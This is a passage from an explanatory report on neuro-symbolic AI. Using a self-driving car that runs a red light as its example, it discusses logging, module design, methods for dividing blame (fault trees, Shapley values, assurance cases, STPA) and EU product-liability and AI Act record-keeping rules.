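Images take up most of the storage. A camera that takes ten full-HD colour images a second produces about 224 gigabytes an hour before compression, while the other items in the minimum record might take 500 bytes per image, or 18 megabytes an hour. Compression makes the images much smaller, but it usually discards some detail, so the network may score the stored image differently in a replay. A company could save space by keeping images only around dramatic events such as hard braking, but it would then have no images of a car driving smoothly through a red light at an empty junction.

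The saved images also show faces and number plates, and a language model's logs may contain private requests. Blurring the faces protects privacy, but the saved image then no longer matches the network's input. Deleting all the data after 30 days, where the law allows it, also protects privacy but leaves nothing to examine if someone reports a failure on day 40.

Checks that must finish before the system acts delay its response. At 40 mph, a car travels about 0.9 metres in 50 milliseconds. Some checks are much faster than that, and the car can write its log while it drives. Exact probabilistic reasoning is harder to speed up, because the work can grow very quickly with the number of facts and rules. Marra and colleagues describe methods that calculate lower and upper limits on a probability and gradually narrow the gap between them. If the probability of "stop" must lie between 0.6 and 0.9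 and the threshold is 0.5, the car can brake without calculating further, and its log will contain a range instead of a single probability.

Named concepts can also reduce accuracy, because the rules receive only what the concepts express. A network might detect that a child on the pavement is about to chase a ball into the road, but "pedestrian: 0.2" doesn't include this information. Engineers could pass extra unnamed values alongside the concepts, which might restore the accuracy but would make part of the decision unreadable. In the Scallop experiments described earlier, the leaf classifier that used named concepts was somewhat less accurate than the network alone, but the speech classifier showed no clear loss.

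Rules can also raise accuracy when they describe the task well. In Li and colleagues' maze game, the hybrid succeeded in 99.4% of games after 50 practice games, while a network alone reached 84.9% after 50,000. They acknowledge that the comparison favoured the hybrid because its program contained the rules of the game.

Monitors and interfaces can introduce their own faults. When Gilpin relabelled a pedestrian as a traffic cone, the program correctly flagged the object as too tall for a cone. But its explanation ended with "Ignoring objects detected to the right", which was where the pedestrian stood. The program also counts only large, nearby, moving objects as threats, which is risky because it excludes a person standing still in the road.

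In another of Gilpin's experiments, a small robot car drove past coloured cones that stood for traffic lights. Its monitor reported an error when red came directly after green. After the error had occurred repeatedly, a learning program added a rule that accepted the sequence. The program was designed to do this because real lights follow different patterns in different places. But if a network kept missing the amber light, the program would also add a rule that accepted the network's mistake. Gilpin notes that a car could likewise learn to drive through red lights by watching emergency vehicles, and recommends that a person verify new rules.

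If a calculation fails in Scallop, for instance because it divides by zero, the language leaves out that result and continues. Li and colleagues chose this behaviour to support probabilistic reasoning, but it can also hide errors. For example, a rule might divide distance by speed to predict when another car will arrive. If that car has stopped, the rule produces no prediction, and an investigator may find no record of the failed calculation.

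### Separate modules or one integrated model

Some designers think the neural and symbolic parts should not be separate. In *Neurosymbolic AI*, a Communications of the ACM news article from the early 2020s, Asim Munawar of IBM called hybrids made of distinct neural and symbolic systems "not the right approach". IBM was working on logical neural networks, in which each neuron represents part of a logical formula, so the network and the rules are the same object. Munawar's main argument was that such a model can learn rules nobody gave it. This might help when a rule is missing. With a separate rule base, the people who maintain it have to notice the gap and write the rule themselves.

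Performance is another reason to integrate. Schuler and colleagues, who favour separation, concede that a system trained as a whole can do better because its parts adapt to one another. In the same article, Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, rejected any special mechanism for symbols and called explainability a "non-issue". He also said the usual training method basically requires every module to be differentiable, meaning that small changes in its input produce measurable changes in its output. Training can then use an error in the final answer to correct the earlier modules.

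Marra and colleagues consider it a misconception that the symbolic part has to be differentiable. For example, a solver can work out which concept values would fit the correct answer, and engineers can then train the network on those values. Engineers can therefore use rules to train a network and still keep the rules separate when the system runs.

The main argument for separate modules is that they give engineers more control. Swarat Chaudhuri of the University of Texas at Austin argued in the article that a layer of familiar symbols can make results easier to understand and let engineers build larger systems from smaller parts. He also wanted firm guarantees, for example that money leaving one bank account always appears in another. Schuler and colleagues add that engineers can replace a module without rewriting the policies around it, as long as its contract stays the same.

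Keeping the neural network separate from the rules makes failures easier to trace. An engineer can run counterfactual tests on the concepts and, if a failure appears after an update, restore the old network while keeping the new rules, or the reverse. In an integrated model, retraining may change both how the system recognises a light and how it reasons about one. The formulas in a logical neural network remain readable, but training can change how much each condition counts, so an investigator also has to read the learned weights.

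However, separation at run time doesn't prevent reasoning shortcuts. The size of the advantage is also unknown, because none of these advocates reports an experiment in which investigators look for the same planted faults in both kinds of system.

Schuler and colleagues think designers should focus on where to put the boundaries. "Red light" is a good candidate because people can usually agree on the right value and an error can be fatal. "This pedestrian looks hesitant" is a worse candidate because people would often disagree about it, and a network that passed on only a yes or no would discard most of what it had detected.

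## How can responsibility for a failure be divided?

The components of a hybrid system often come from different companies. A carmaker might write its own driving rules but buy the network that detects red lights from one supplier and the monitor for that network from another. If the car runs a red light and injures somebody, all three companies will want to know their share of the responsibility.

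Responsibility could mean several things. A component's causal contribution is its part in a failure that has already happened. Its share of future risk is the part it can be expected to play in later failures. Its supplier's legal liability is what a court can make the supplier pay. A car's detector could account for half of next year's expected failures even if it had nothing to do with yesterday's failure, and its supplier could owe nothing because it built exactly what the carmaker ordered.

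### Shares of future risk

Suppose the car can run a red light in two ways. The rule may be wrong for that junction (probability 0.001), or the detector may miss the lamp (0.02) and the monitor may miss the detector's mistake (0.05). All three events are independent.

Engineers often draw this as a fault tree, a diagram that works backwards from a failure to the faults that could produce it. Here, an "or" at the top joins the wrong rule to an "and", which joins the detector's miss and the monitor's miss. The probability of both misses is 0.02 × 0.05 = 0.001, so this route to failure is as likely as the wrong rule.

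| Route to the failure | Expected failures per million red lights |
|---|---|
| Wrong rule only | 999 |
| Detector and monitor only | 999 |
| Both routes at once | 1 |
| Total | 1,999 |

The wrong rule is sufficient for 1,000 of the 1,999 failures, or about 50%. The route that requires both the detector and the monitor to fail also accounts for 1,000, so each of them has a share of about 50% too. The three shares add up to about 150% because every failure that needs two faults counts once for each. Reliability engineers call this kind of share Fussell–Vesely importance, and such shares aren't meant to add up to 100%. A perfect detector would prevent about half the failures, and so would a perfect monitor, but installing both would prevent only that same half.

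Although the three parts have equal shares, the carmaker shouldn't necessarily spend equally on them. Halving any one of the probabilities cuts the total risk by about a quarter, but halving may be cheap for one part and impossible for another. Lowering the rule's probability by 0.0005 cuts the total by 25%, while lowering the detector's by the same amount, from 0.02 to 0.0195, cuts it by just over 1%.

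The shares also depend heavily on whether the detector and monitor fail independently. If glare affects both, so that the monitor misses half of the lamps that the detector misses, their route has a probability of 0.01. The detector and monitor then each have a share of about 91% and the rule has about 9%, even though the rule hasn't changed.

### Dividing one past failure

At one red light in a million, the rule was wrong, the detector missed the lamp, the monitor missed the mistake, and the car did not stop. Correcting only one part would not have stopped it, but correcting the rule and either of the other two would have.

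The Shapley value, a method from game theory, divides a joint result among its contributors. Applying it to a car's failure to stop means considering every order in which engineers could correct the parts one at a time. In each order, the part whose correction makes the car stop gets the credit, and a part's share of responsibility is its average credit across all the orders.

| Order of correction | Correction that makes the car stop |
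|---|---|
| Rule, detector, monitor | Detector |
| Rule, monitor, detector | Monitor |
| Detector, rule, monitor | Rule |
| Monitor, rule, detector | Rule |
| Detector, monitor, rule | Rule |
| Monitor, detector, rule | Rule |

The rule is decisive in four of the six orders, so its share is two thirds. The detector and the monitor get one sixth each. In general, for n parts, the share of part i is

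βᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

where S runs over every group of parts that leaves out i, |S| is the number of parts in the group, and v is 1 if correcting the group prevents the failure and 0 if it doesn't. For the rule, the empty group adds nothing, the detector alone and the monitor alone add 1/6 each, and the two together add 1/3.

Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2021), in *On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, compared this with other methods. Their subject is teams of decision-making agents, not neuro-symbolic systems, but the methods carry over to this failure and give quite different answers:

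| Method | Rule | Detector | Monitor | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | 2/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1 |
| Banzhaf index | 3/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1¼ |
| Marginal contribution | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The Banzhaf index uses the same formula but gives every group the same weight, here 1/4, and the resulting shares of blame can add up to more than the whole failure. Marginal contribution measures only the effect of correcting each part alone. No single correction would have stopped the car, so every part's share is zero.

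One serious argument for the Shapley value is that no other method has all three of these properties: the shares add up to the whole, parts that contribute equally get equal shares, and a part's share depends only on what correcting it adds to each group, never falling when those additions grow. Triantafyllou and colleagues restate the proof.

But the Shapley value lacks some other desirable properties. One is that an agent should never receive more blame for behaviour that leaves the team's result equally good or better, given what the others did. Suppose the rule is wrong and the monitor isn't working. The car runs the light whether or not the detector sees the lamp, so a miss makes the result no worse. Yet the Shapley value gives the detector no blame if it sees the lamp and one sixth if it misses. Marginal contribution does have the property, and gives the detector zero in both cases.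 Many people would still side with the Shapley value here, because the detector did make a mistake, and no calculation can determine which property matters more.

The result also depends on how the parts are counted. If one company sells the detector and monitor as a single perception unit, there are only two parts to correct. Both corrections are necessary, so each part gets half the responsibility. The rule's share drops from two thirds to a half, although only the packaging has changed.

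The Shapley value can also divide the expected risk. Averaged over all 1,999 failures, it gives the rule about 50% and the other two about 25% each. These figures add up to 100%, but they don't show how many failures a perfect detector would prevent. The importance shares are better for planning repairs, and the Shapley value is better when a complete division is needed, such as for splitting a bill.

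### Assurance cases

These figures are of little use without good evidence for 0.001, 0.02 and 0.05. In safety engineering, that evidence belongs in an assurance case, a structured argument that connects evidence about the parts to a claim about the whole system. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, stress that assurance requires a justified claim that failures will stay below some bound, and that making a component more reliable isn't enough.

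For the car, the claim might be that it runs no more than two in 1,000 red lights. It rests on four smaller claims:

| Claim | Possible evidence |
|---|---|
| The rule is wrong at no more than 0.1% of junctions | Review of the rule at a random sample of junctions |
| The detector misses no more than 2% of red lamps | Test on labelled images |
| The monitor misses no more than 5% of the detector's mistakes | Test on mistaken detections |
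| The monitor is no worse on the lamps that the detector really misses | Test of both together, or an argument from their design |

The last claim, that the two parts fail independently, is easy to leave out because it isn't about any one component and no supplier is likely to provide evidence for it. Assuming independence also saves the engineers nearly 2,800 tests. If neither part makes a mistake in its test, 149 images are enough to be 95% confident of the detector's figure, and 59 artificial mistakes are enough for the monitor's. To show directly that the pair misses no more than one lamp in 1,000, the engineers would need about 3,000 images without a joint miss.

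Bloomfield and Rushby write that systems whose failure would be catastrophic typically have to fail less than once in a billion demands, which testing alone can't establish. Engineers also need a nearly complete understanding of how the system works, which Bloomfield and Rushby consider infeasible for machine learning. They therefore prefer to trust learned components as little as possible and to surround them with simpler guards that engineers can analyse. If the car's engineers didn't trust the detector at all, they would assume that it misses every lamp. The monitor would then be the only protection, and they could claim only that the car runs about five red lights in 100. Bloomfield and Rushby concede that a car's guard usually needs machine learning too, to perceive the road.

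An assurance case helps divide responsibility because it records who claimed what. After a failure, an investigator can look for a false claim, but every claim may have been true. Even the failure in which all three parts went wrong should happen about once in a million red lights when all the claims are true.

### Interactions that a fault tree leaves out

In each of the three faults in the fault tree above, a component does its own job badly. The tree omits feature interactions, which Bloomfield and Rushby consider a frequent cause of failure in complex systems. They attribute the Boeing 737 MAX crashes and the Chernobyl nuclear accident at least partly to such interactions.

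System Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method developed by the safety engineer Nancy Leveson, looks for such interactions. Analysts map who or what controls each process, including drivers, managers and regulators as well as software. They then take each command and work out when it would be dangerous to withhold it, to give it, to give it at the wrong time, or to end it too soon or too late. For the command "stop", this might produce:

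| How "stop" becomes dangerous | Example | In the fault tree? |
|---|---|---|
| The car doesn't give it | The detector and monitor both miss the lamp | Yes |
| The car gives it in the wrong place | The car stops on a level crossing for a red light beyond the tracks | No |
| The car gives it too late | Each check finishes within its time limit, but together they use up the braking distance | No |
| The car ends it too soon | The light turns green while somebody is still crossing | No |

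Every component could meet its specification in the last three cases. An engineer could add these cases to the fault tree afterwards, but the tree doesn't help the engineer think of them.

There is still little evidence for using STPA with machine learning. Bloomfield and Rushby cite work by Jatho and colleagues, who applied it to a system that monitors prescription drugs and to face recognition in criminal justice, and found previously unrecognised hazards in both. These results show that STPA can find overlooked hazards, but they don't measure how many it still misses. STPA also doesn't produce probabilities. The 50% shares are therefore shares of the risk the engineers modelled, and the total risk may be larger.

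If the two conflicting rules from the earlier example stop the car on the tracks, whoever combined them is responsible. An equation with terms for only the rule, the detector and the monitor can't assign responsibility to that person or team.

### Who pays under European law

A court has to decide who pays even if the engineers never agree on what caused the failure. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) on product liability gives EU member states until 9 December 2026 to put new rules into national law. The rules cover products that first reach the market or enter service after 8 December 2026, while the old directive from 1985 continues to apply to earlier ones. An injured person will sue under a national version of the rules, such as the French or Polish one. Member states may not make the protection stronger or weaker except where the directive allows it.

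The new rules treat software as a product, and a component can be intangible. According to DataGuidance's *EU* (2024), Recital 13 makes clear that developers of AI systems count as manufacturers. Free and open-source software is exempt if it is developed or supplied outside commercial activity. People can claim for death, injury, damage to property not used exclusively for work, and loss of private data.

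The claimant must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused damage, but not that anyone was careless. The test for a defect applies to the product as a whole, which is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider the foreseeable effects of other products connected to it and of its ability to keep learning. A dangerous interaction between two sound components can therefore make a car defective.

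The carmaker is liable for a defective component that it built in or allowed somebody else to build in. The component's maker is also liable if the component made the car defective. They can be jointly and severally liable, so the injured person can recover the full amount from either. The component's maker avoids liability by proving that the defect came from the car's design or from the carmaker's instructions. If the carmaker ordered a detector that misses 2% of lamps and relied on it too heavily, the detector's supplier might well succeed with this defence.

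An injured person seldom has the logs. If the claim is plausible, the court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence, as far as this is necessary and proportionate, and to present it in an understandable form. The court must protect trade secrets but can still order their disclosure. The European Union directive also lets claimants rely on several presumptions, each of which the defendant may rebut:

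- The court presumes a defect if the defendant fails to disclose the evidence, if the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if an obvious malfunction caused the damage in ordinary use.
- It presumes that the defect caused the damage if the product was defective and the damage is typical of such a defect.
- It presumes the defect, the causal link or both if technical or scientific complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that they are likely.

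The last presumption could matter a good deal for hybrid systems. At least five faults can make the car in the earlier example run a red light, and an outside expert may be unable to tell them apart. The claimant doesn't need to, because running a visible red light would probably count as an obvious malfunction whichever component caused it.

These presumptions resolve uncertainty in the opposite direction from a principle that Triantafyllou and colleagues propose, that no agent should receive more blame merely because its behaviour is not fully known. They base it on the maxim that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. The principle is natural for punishment, but in a claim for compensation somebody has to bear the loss, and the company is better placed than the victim to keep records.

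Manufacturers can also avoid liability if scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anybody to discover the defect, although member states may exclude this defence in some circumstances. A manufacturer whose network had learned a reasoning shortcut would find this hard to argue, since researchers have published tests for shortcuts. Manufacturers can normally also avoid liability by showing that the defect probably arose after the sale, but not if it came from a software update under their control.

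### What the law will require companies to record

The EU's AI Act separately requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, according to the European Commission's *Article 12* page. The logs must help identify dangerous situations and substantial modifications, and support monitoring after the system is on the market.

The article lists specific log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in public places. Those systems must record the start and end of each use, the database they searched, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. For other high-risk systems, the logs must be "appropriate to the intended purpose". The article doesn't expressly require concept scores, rule versions or thresholds, so a company could perhaps comply with a log that is useless for telling a perception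 error from an outdated rule. Technical standards may eventually be more specific. For now, AESIA, Spain's AI supervisor, offers a non-binding guide to record-keeping.

Providers must keep the logs they control for at least six months, according to the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*. The European Commission's *Article 26* page gives the same minimum for organisations that use the systems. An injured person has three years to sue after learning of the damage, the defect and the company responsible, and the right to compensation usually ends ten years after the product reached the market. A company could therefore lawfully delete the log long before a claim arrives. Disclosure covers evidence "at the defendant's disposal", so it is unclear whether a court would presume a defect because a log no longer exists.

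According to the European Commission's *Article 25* page, the Act also requires the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers of components or models to agree in writing on what information and technical access the provider needs. This could give a company in the carmaker's position in another industry a right to the detector's records. *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026), from the Brussels think tank CERRE, cautions that real supply chains are often more complex and changeable than the Act's fixed roles suggest.

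None of these duties for high-risk systems will apply yet in December 2026. They were due to start in August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them because standards and national authorities were not ready. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as biometric identification, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products under certain safety laws, such as medical devices. Systems already on the market before the relevant date are exempt until their design changes significantly, though those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

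These duties mostly don't apply to cars, because the Act leaves vehicle safety to sectoral rules, which are supposed to adopt corresponding requirements eventually. The same regulation also lists the types of AI that official assessment bodies can apply to examine, with one code for symbolic AI and several for machine learning, but none for a combination of the two. A hybrid may therefore need a body with both kinds of expertise, and none of these codes mentions the interface between the two parts.

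### Paying without finding the cause

Suppose all three parts failed at one junction and the injured person is entitled to €90,000. The court can order the carmaker to pay all of it without deciding whether the rule, the detector or the monitor mattered most. A contract between the companies can't reduce what the injured person receives. The carmaker also remains liable for the full amount if somebody else's act or omission contributed to the harm, although the court may reduce the payment if the injured person was also at fault.

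The carmaker can then try to recover part of the money from its suppliers if they are liable too. The European Union directive leaves this to national law and gives no formula. Each supplier would owe €15,000 under the Shapley value and €30,000 under equal division. If one company supplied the detector and monitor as a single unit, it would owe €45,000 under the Shapley value. If the detector came from a small software company and the carmaker had agreed in the contract not to pursue it, the software company would owe the carmaker nothing, however badly its detector performed.

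The companies could also settle before anyone examines the logs. The injured person would be paid, but the carmaker would still need to find all three faults before it could safely repair its other cars.
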